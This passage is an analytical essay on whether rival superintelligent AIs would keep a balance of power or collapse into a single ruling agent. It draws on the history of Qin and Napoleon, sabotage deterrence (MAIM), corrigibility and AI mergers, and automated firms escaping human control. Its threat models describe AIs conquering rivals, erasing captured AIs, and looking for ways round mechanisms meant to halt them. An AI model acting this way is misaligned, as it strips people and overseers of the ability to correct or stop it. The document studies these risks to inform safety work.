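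With more than two sides, it is less obvious that shares should follow strength. Proportional shares for powers of strength 3, 4, 5 and 10 would be about 14, 18, 23 and 45 per cent. But the 3 and the 5 have the same bargaining position, because either can give the 10 a majority, and the three smaller powers can defeat the 10 only by all joining together. The 3 might therefore demand as much as the 5. The agreed shares would also stop matching the powers' strength as soon as one power began to grow faster than the others.

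If the AIs divided space among themselves, the division might eventually need no enforcement. Millidge thought that warfare over very long distances would mostly favour the defender, so an AI that had settled a distant region could probably keep it. But settling a distant galaxy securely might take thousands or even millions of years. Until then, an AI strong enough to stop its rivals' launches could take nearly everything for itself, so the others would have to keep balancing against it on Earth or build an enforcer that none of them could overrule.

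## What the history of balances of power shows

Waltz thought his account of balancing applied in every century, but he drew it mainly from modern European history. If Europe was unusual, its long balance of power is a poor guide to what rival superintelligences would do. Scholars have since examined much older systems of states, and in many of them one power came to dominate the rest.

### How often one power came to dominate

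*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) applies the theory outside modern Europe. A companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), presents eight case studies, including the Assyrian empire, the Greek cities' struggle with Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, and the Americas between 1400 and 1800.

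The editors tested the theory generously. Where one power came to dominate, they also asked whether its rivals had at least tried to stop it. They counted an alliance as balancing only if it aimed to check a power that might dominate the whole system, rather than a local enemy. They also counted copying the strongest power's weapons or institutions as balancing.

The usual outcome in these cases was dominance. The book also draws on a wider survey of more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) reports that the survey found balanced and unbalanced outcomes about equally common, and that most systems moved towards dominance by one power. Nexon reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) and likewise concluded that balance is not the normal condition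 of international politics.

But dominance in this sense requires much less control than a singleton would have. Kaufman and colleagues classify a system as mainly hierarchical if one power dominates most of it politically and militarily. The Roman Empire counts as such a power, although it never subdued the Parthian Empire to its east. A dominant power may also control its neighbours' foreign policy without governing them. So the survey does not show that half of all state systems ended under a single ruler.

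These systems were also regional, so new powers could enter from outside. Russia and the United States each entered the European system and helped stop a leading state from taking it over. If superintelligences competed for the whole Earth, there would be no outside powers to join the contest, though laboratories might still build new AIs.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

The clearest failure of balancing was in China. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Victoria Hui, 2004) compares the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC with the European states of 1495 to 1815. Both systems had frequent wars, shifting alliances and rulers who hoped to dominate the other states. For three centuries, the Chinese system behaved much as Waltz would have predicted. One state after another tried to dominate, and each failed because others combined against it or because it expanded too far.

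Qin, in the far west, was at first weaker than the other great powers. In 356 BC it began reforms, most of which it copied from its rivals and applied more thoroughly. It replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit, extended its administration down to individual households, and introduced universal conscription. It also gave land to every registered man and taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence. Before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those 51.

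Qin's six main rivals understood balancing and even had a name, *hezong*, for the policy of uniting against Qin. But they formed only eight alliances in response to Qin's 51 wars. Three of these alliances defeated Qin without doing it lasting damage, and Qin defeated or broke up the other five.

One reason was that the six were busy taking land from each other. They fought among themselves in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded a state whose army was already fighting elsewhere. It was also unclear for a long time which state was most dangerous. Qi, in the east, was stronger than Qin until about 288 BC. An alliance that Qin had encouraged crushed Qi four years later, which removed the main obstacle to Qin's rise.

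Qin also divided its opponents by deceit. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon his alliance with Qi, then handed over only six. The furious king attacked Qin alone and lost. In 247 BC an alliance under the sole command of a general from Wei drove Qin back. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

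By about 257 BC Qin held roughly half of the territory in the system, and its six rivals together could no longer match its strength. An alliance under a united command still defeated Qin in 247 BC, which suggests that such a command can make up for some weakness in numbers. But no later alliance was effective, and between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered all six states, one at a time.

The first ruler of the unified empire died about a decade later. Rebellions broke out, and the Qin dynasty fell in 206 BC, 15 years after unification. The Han dynasty then rebuilt the empire using Qin's administrative institutions. China split into rival states for most of the period between AD 220 and 589, although Oxford University Press' article describes the unification as permanent. Even conquering an entire state system did not give Qin the lasting control that Bostrom expected of a singleton.

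### Why no state conquered Europe

European states balanced more effectively than Qin's rivals, but the states trying to dominate Europe were also weaker than Qin. When France and the Habsburgs fought for supremacy after 1495, they hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. Hui calls these "self-weakening expedients" because they brought in troops and money quickly but damaged the state later. Lenders demanded control of future taxes, and unpaid soldiers mutinied. Since even the strongest states struggled to win decisively or to hold what they took, many wars ended with borders little changed.

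The French Revolution swept most of these methods away. France introduced conscription, national taxation and promotion by merit, as Qin had done, and by 1810 Napoleon was close to dominating the continent. Hui gives several reasons why he failed where Qin had succeeded:

| | Qin | Napoleonic France |
|---|---|---|
| **Troops** | It raised 600,000 men from its own population to invade Chu. | It relied on allies for half of the 600,000 men it sent into Russia. |
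| **Defeated enemies** | It killed captured armies so that its enemies could not recover. | It needed defeated states as allies, so they could rebuild and change sides. |
| **Conquered land** | It took over states with working bureaucracies and made them prefectures. | It took over states with weaker administrations, which were harder to absorb. |
| **Warning to others** | Its reforms resembled those of its rivals and caused little alarm for decades. | Its revolution made it an obvious threat to everyone. |
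| **Remaining rivals** | They had exhausted one another. | Britain was rich enough to tempt its allies away. |

The difference in troops is especially striking because France may have had more people, about 25 million, than all the warring Chinese states combined.

We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most. Other scholars argue that overexpansion rather than balancing defeated Napoleon. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule everything must eventually attack neutrals and allies too, so the issue is how to do it without facing them all at once. She also thinks neither outcome was inevitable.

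If she is right about the causes, what a leading AI depends on may matter as much as its strength. An AI that had its own factories and chips and ran them with loyal copies of itself would resemble Qin, while one that needed foreign suppliers and human partners would be more like Napoleon, because its rivals could try to win those partners over.

### Sea powers and the United States

Europe's record of balancing also applies mainly to leading land powers. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) report that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers or comparably strong sea powers. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, a study of coalitions over five centuries, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that as naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against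 the leading sea power became fewer and smaller, and that more states allied with it than against it.

They attributed the difference to the powers' aims. A leading land power threatens to take its neighbours' territory, while sea powers care more about access to markets. A leading AI that mainly sold useful services might likewise meet little resistance. But a sea power could not easily occupy a large country even if it wanted to, whereas an AI that had made itself useful everywhere might be able to take control later. Its trading partners would therefore have more reason to worry than Britain's did.

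The United States was unusually powerful after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Balancing theory seemed to predict that the other great powers would combine against it, but for years no such coalition formed. France's foreign minister said in 1999 that his country's entire foreign policy aimed at a world with several centers of power, yet France remained an American ally. Some scholars called diplomatic resistance to the United States "soft balancing". Critics replied that it was ordinary diplomatic friction.

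Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the United States was so far ahead that opposing it would be very expensive. An alliance would have been weaker than the sum of its members, because they would still have had separate armies and interests. The United States is also an ocean away from most other great powers, which are close to one another. If one of them had armed itself to challenge Washington, its neighbours would have felt threatened first and might have turned to the United States for help.

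Brooks and Wohlforth later added that economic growth no longer translates into military power as directly as it once did, so a rising country such as China finds it harder to catch up. *The End of the American Era*, a reply to their 2023 essay, accepts that the United States is still the strongest country but denies that it is the only great power. If the reply is right, China narrowed the gap mainly by growing, without the help of a grand coalition.

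Kokotajlo drew a similar lesson for AI in 2019. He wrote that the second to tenth most powerful projects could combine to defeat the leader, but that countries in the same position usually don't. He expected two or three blocs of nearly equal strength instead. He also thought a large coalition would struggle to keep its discoveries from the leader, because it would leak more than a single project. One critic answered that the leader would need other people's chips, energy and innovations, so a project that hoarded its discoveries would fall behind projects that traded.

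The comparison with countries is weaker than it looks. The other great powers did not unite against the United States, but it did not try to conquer them, and several had nuclear weapons to protect themselves. Their behavior is therefore little evidence of what they would have done if they had expected the United States to end their independence.

### Which obstacles would remain for AIs

Many empires stopped growing because conquest took too many resources, even where no alliance opposed them. An AI would need far less of some of these resources.

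Distance is the most obvious obstacle to conquest. A power's strength declines as it moves away from home, which political scientists call the *loss-of-strength gradient*. Suppose an empire has a strength of 10 at home and loses 1 for every 100 kilometres its army travels. It can defeat a neighbour with a strength of 4 only within 600 kilometres. Qin got around this by seizing nearby land and using it as a base for the next campaign. Distance does not weaken a cyberattack, but soldiers, robots and fuel have to travel, so distance would protect an AI's factories better than its software.

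Empires also needed officials to govern the land they conquered. Kaufman and colleagues note that better administration and faster communication let rulers control larger areas, and that conquest more easily leads to dominance when the victor can use what it captures. If a leader with a strength of 10 defeats a rival with 5, it rises to 14 if it can use four-fifths of the captured resources, but only to 10.5 if it can use a tenth. Captured chips could run the victor's software almost immediately, whereas a conquered province might take a generation to become loyal. But faster communication would also help weaker AIs form alliances.

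Revolt would probably become a weaker obstacle to conquest. People attached to their own nation resist foreign rule, and such resistance helped end Europe's colonial empires. An AI that captured a rival's data centre could erase the rival, leaving no defeated AI to rebel. Humans might still resist, but they could do much less damage to an economy that no longer needed their labour.

Qin repeatedly bribed ministers to betray their own governments, a method that would be harder to use against AIs. Bribery would not work on an AI whose copies all shared its goals, but it might still work on the companies and officials who controlled the AI's computers.

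Conquest is harder now than it was for Qin because nuclear weapons, which had no ancient equivalent, can protect even a country much weaker than the leader. But this protection would weaken if the leader could disable the weapons or restore itself from backups.

AI is probably more likely to make conquest easier than to improve alliances. Faster negotiation helps only if the parties want to cooperate, and Qin's rivals failed mainly because each preferred its own short-term gains. If no coalition formed early against a leading AI, it might therefore face fewer obstacles than Qin did.

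### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope to preserve a balance without relying on a coalition. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that no major power would stand by while a rival used AI to gain dominance over it. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

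A state would begin by spying on rival projects. If one came too close to dominance, the state could launch cyberattacks, then sabotage chip supplies or power stations, and as a last resort strike data centres with missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this will develop by itself, because data centres are large and easy to damage. They want governments to make it more orderly by agreeing on the steps of escalation, leaving important AI facilities open to attack, and perhaps installing off-switches under joint control.

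The threat of sabotage avoids a major weakness of alliances, since a single state might be able to stop the leader. The Chinese states needed a combined army to defeat Qin, but one successful cyberattack might disable a training run. States would still be tempted to leave the sabotage to others, though less so if only two countries had the necessary spies and weapons.

For the threat to be credible, carrying it out must be better than waiting. Let $L$ be what a state loses if its rival gains dominance, $q$ the probability that the rival's project will succeed if left alone, $s$ the probability that sabotage would prevent this, and $C$ the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile when

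$$q > \frac{C}{sL}$$

Suppose $L$ is 100 and $C$ is 20. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, a state should act once it thinks the project has more than a 25 per cent chance of success. If the rival spreads its computers across many hidden sites and sabotage works only 30 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 67 per cent, and by then it may be too late to act. Sabotage is also worth less if it only delays the project by a few months.

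Analysts at RAND questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, based on its judgement of how far a rival's research had advanced and what it would lead to. A mistaken judgement could start a war between nuclear powers. Governments that expected such attacks would also have reason to bury or disperse their data centres, which would make the threat less effective.

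By 2026 much of the debate concerned whether states could see enough of each other's work for such threats to succeed. Counting chips may not be enough, because by some estimates better training methods make a given amount of computing power about three times as effective each year, and improvements made after training add another factor of three. If both continued, the same data centre could be nine times as effective after a year without any visible change. States have also hidden much larger projects. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons while running a secret programme that employed about 40,000 people, and Western intelligence agencies did not learn its true size until members defected.

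One response is to make AI development easier to monitor. A 2026 proposal would place most of the world's advanced chips in a few secure sites under an international organisation. Both the organisation and every member state would be able to halt dangerous work at these sites. An organisation that controlled so much computing power could itself become a singleton, so the members' ability to stop it would have to work in practice, even once there were AIs clever enough to look for a way round it.

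Equal access to AI might not preserve the balance either, because one country could still outgrow the others. Its rivals would then have to decide whether its economic growth justified sabotage.

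## Whether a coming collapse makes multipolar analysis pointless

The last step of the argument is that if every attempt to preserve a balance of power fails and a singleton forms, studying rivalry between AIs would have been a waste of time.

### The case for ignoring the multipolar period

If one agency controls everything, its goals determine how everything turns out. As Millidge explains in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), people would own property only as long as the singleton let them. Safeguards that rely on rivalry would also stop working. Nobody could reward one AI for exposing another's plot, and no coalition could form against the singleton. Fear of setting a precedent wouldn't protect anyone either, because the singleton would have no equals who could use the precedent against it.

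The period of rivalry might also be very short compared with what follows. If it lasts 20 years and the singleton lasts a billion, more than 99.99999 per cent of the future comes afterwards. This suggests that people should concentrate on *alignment*, giving an AI goals that serve humanity. Millidge points out that on this view developers get only one attempt, and careful developers must finish before careless ones.

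But even a small influence on a long future is valuable. If work on the multipolar period made a billion years under the singleton 0.1 per cent better, the gain would equal a million good years, or 50,000 times the length of the rivalry. The argument therefore works only if nothing people do during the rivalry affects what follows.

### How the starting balance carries over

That premise is least plausible if the singleton forms by merger, because the terms would depend on how strong the parties were beforehand. Suppose AI A is indifferent to people and AI B wants a good future for them. A war would destroy a fifth of all resources, so they agree to merge and split the resources this saves equally. If B has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war, its goal gets 18 per cent of the merged agent's resources. If people first help B raise that chance to 30 per cent, its goal gets 34 per cent, and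 it keeps the extra 16 percentage points for as long as the merged agent lasts.

This reply fails if none of the merging AIs cares about people, since their division of the resources would then make no difference to humanity. It also works differently for conquest, where the loser's goal gets nothing, though helping B would still improve the odds that the conqueror was friendly.

Countries face a similar problem of timing. Forethought advises "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to use their leverage while the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China. If the United States came to produce 99 per cent of world output, these countries would have little left to bargain with. Bostrom likewise thought that a singleton created before anyone gained a decisive lead could share its benefits more equally than one created by whoever gained that lead.

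### AIs that people can correct

The prospect of mergers also affects which safety methods are worth using. Some researchers want AIs to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can shut them down or change how they work. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that a corrigible AI probably could not merge with one that was not corrigible or was corrigible in a different way.

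The difficulty is who would control the successor. If the corrigible AI's owners could alter the successor, they could later take over everything the other AI had contributed, so the other AI would refuse to merge. If they could not, the corrigible AI would be putting its resources beyond their control by merging, which its design should prevent.

An AI that cannot merge may fall behind those that can. In an earlier example, two AIs that stayed separate each spent 30 per cent of its resources guarding against the other. Merged AIs could invest that share in growth. Dai concluded that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs.

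There may be ways around the problem. Corrigible AIs could merge if their owners agreed to govern the successor jointly, though each owner would have to give up some control. A treaty about resources would let each AI keep answering to its own people, but the other parties would need some assurance that those people could not order it to break the treaty.

Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) still lists the concentration of power that could result from AIs' ability to coordinate, along with the difficulty of winning a race under safety constraints. His argument about corrigibility is itself multipolar analysis. A developer that ignored other AIs because it expected a singleton might choose a safety method that left its own AI unable to join the merger.

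### The time before the collapse

A multipolar period could last decades or longer, and it may be the last time people can influence the outcome. Millidge thinks its main benefit would be the chance to learn from mistakes. He doubts that alignment researchers in 2015 could have worked out how to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors, but a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked reasonably well. With many AIs, better ones would soon replace a flawed first attempt, though this helps only while the mistakes are small enough for people to survive.

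Each extra year of a multipolar world could be worth more than the year before. Dai's 2025 list describes AI risk as highly *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of many separate problems could cause disaster. Suppose there are ten such problems, each has an even chance of ruining the future if nobody solves it, and people solve one a year. The chance of a good outcome is then about 0.1 per cent at the start, 3 per cent after five years and 50 per cent after nine. The first year adds about 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds 50. If the real problems are like this, a slightly longer multipolar period could make a large difference.

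People could also use the time to set up institutions. Like Salib and Goldstein, the researcher Guive Assadi wants AIs to be able to own property, partly to give them a stake in the legal system. He adds in *The case for AI property rights* that companies would then have to persuade their AIs to hand over part of their wages to cover training and running costs, which would give the companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) also covers sudden jumps in the ability to coordinate. Such a jump would seriously threaten the proposal if Dai is right that AIs able to merge would not need law.

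A singleton could be temporary too. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life. Rivalry would then resume among its successors.

### Harm along the way

A later singleton cannot undo a war that kills everyone. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025), an essay inviting proposals to the Foresight Institute, a research funder, warns that countries might launch catastrophic attacks if they thought a rival project was about to take over the world. Expecting a singleton could therefore cause a war even if the rival project would have failed.

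If the period of rivalry has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the singleton that follows has a 50 per cent chance of having good goals, the overall chance of a good future is 47.5 per cent. Reducing the risk of extinction to 3 per cent raises this to 48.5 per cent, about the same gain as raising the chance of good goals from 50 to 51 per cent. Someone who cared only about the end state would still have to compare how hard the two improvements would be to achieve.

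Beliefs about the collapse also affect how developers behave before it. Millidge notes that if several AIs are going to coexist, a developer can finish months or even years late without disaster. If a singleton is likely and would probably be bad, even a developer with no hope of winning has a reason to race, because a close pursuer leaves the leader less time to gain a decisive advantage. He also sees a paradox in safety work: defences that stop a misaligned AI from taking over would also stop an aligned one from disabling its dangerous rivals. To judge any of these policies, developers need some view of how rival AIs would behave.

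### Politics inside a singleton

Bostrom's definition allows a singleton to contain many agents with their own goals. He suggested that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies so that a mistake in one would not ruin the rest. The inhabitants or their representatives could decide a singleton's goals, presumably by continuing to bargain and form factions.

They might also fight over who controlled it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that giving one organisation ultimate power intensifies the contest inside it and tends to favour the ruthless. Research on coalitions, voting and enforceable agreements would therefore stay useful in a world republic or under a treaty, but it would be of little use if a machine with one fixed goal ran everything through copies that never disagreed.

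### Which world is safer

If people can influence whether a singleton forms, they need to know whether to want one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare two worlds in which each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. In one, a single superintelligence defeats all the others, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. In the other, a large population of superintelligences survives, and about a tenth of them are aligned.

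They tentatively conclude that the second world is safer. If a tenth of the AIs are aligned, that might be enough to protect people, and humans could also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do. If each AI independently has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned, a population of 100 has about a 0.003 per cent chance of containing no aligned AI.

Their main caveat is that the AIs might keep fighting one another, with humanity as a "civilian casualty". In that case, gambling once on a single AI could be the better choice. If such conflict had a 2 per cent chance of wiping out humanity each decade, humanity's chance of surviving would fall below 10 per cent after about 1,140 years.

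The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since all the developers' methods might share a flaw. In the extreme case, there would be a 10 per cent chance that every AI was aligned and a 90 per cent chance that none was, so a large population would be no safer than a singleton. One reader of the draft expected something close to this, because methods good enough to align one AI would probably align most of them. Shared flaws are also hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when all the agents in a group have the same weakness, their shared mistakes look like well-founded agreement.

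More varied designs would make shared failures less likely, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that variety could also stop developers from using one alignment method for every AI. Similarly, they think that having more AI projects would shorten the leader's head start but make it harder for humanity to agree not to build dangerous AIs, or to detect and disable them.

Even if a tenth of the AIs started out aligned, they might not keep a tenth of the power. Suppose the other AIs grow by 50 per cent a year, while the aligned ones spend a little on helping people and grow by 45 per cent. The aligned AIs' share would fall from 10 to about 2 per cent in 50 years. Millidge adds that AIs would keep revising their opinions as they learned from one another, and that almost any random change would move them further from human values.

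Aligned AIs could avoid the slower growth by investing as much as their rivals at first and helping people once they were secure. This would work only if they eventually became secure and humans could survive until then. Millidge thinks a minority of rogue AIs need not be a disaster if defence is at least as easy as attack, just as societies survive having some criminals. In his 2025 list, Dai instead treats an advantage for attackers as likely. If he is right, one hostile AI might do enormous damage whatever the other 99 wanted, and the 10 per cent comparison would favour the multipolar world much less.

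### Automated firms that nobody controls

Humanity could also lose control without any AI taking over. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job. Firms that automate less fall behind, so nearly all firms automate. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that can run without people.

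The web sells goods at very low prices, so it is hard to prove in court that it harms consumers. Its firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer follow the firms' activities. By the time people realise that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down. The web gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

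The story ends the same way in versions where companies automate engineering before management, or where banks automate too and keep up with the firms. Critch calls this kind of process *robust* because it continues when someone disrupts part of it, and *agent-agnostic* because it does not matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, so persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than diverting one member. Similarly, he thinks reducing the pressure to compete may be easier than fixing the AIs one at a time.

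One critic objected that these firms must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, because an AI that really served a firm's shareholders would work as hard to secure their oxygen as to build the firm's next factory. Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. A company's board might tell its AI to stop consulting it because the meetings slow the company down. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but none wants to be the only one to keep them, and antitrust law may prevent the boards from making an agreement. Small losses of alignment can also compound. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserved 99.99 per cent of a firm's alignment, only 37 per cent would remain.

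Another critic thought that well-aligned AIs could work out how to cooperate, so developers should solve alignment first. That might work if the AIs found a solution before competition weakened their owners' control. In his story, Critch warns of what could happen if they didn't find one in time.

### When competition decides the future

Assadi studies the same danger over a longer period. He calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same amount of land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, although nobody had chosen this for humanity.

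He identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
- Independent powers could coordinate closely enough to do the same. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot each day, and they enforced the rules themselves.
- Defence could be so much easier than attack that a group could safely ignore its competitors, as the Andaman Islanders could before ships reached them.

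If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are missing, multiplying their probabilities of being missing gives a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. Someone might put the chance of no world government at 60 per cent, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 50 per cent, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage after that at 70 per cent:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.21$$

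The result assumes that humanity does not die out or lose power to AIs first. Assadi argues that a person would need to be very confident about at least one of the conditions to dismiss the danger, but he does not defend any particular figure.

AIs would meet the second condition if they coordinated almost perfectly, but he doubts that they will, partly because rivals may not be able to trust software they have examined together. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write a program for checking nuclear disarmament that looked honest but would let a country cheat. The winning program looked ordinary but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Two AIs building a joint successor would have to rule out similar tricks by a far more capable opponent.

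A singleton would meet the first condition, so people worried about uncontrolled competition have a reason to welcome one. Assadi warns that it could also become a permanent tyranny and thinks stronger coordination between independent powers may be a more promising goal.

A singleton might also form too late. Competition can change what the competitors want. In one extreme case, which Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it does not help them compete. A singleton that formed after such a change would preserve the values that competition had produced.
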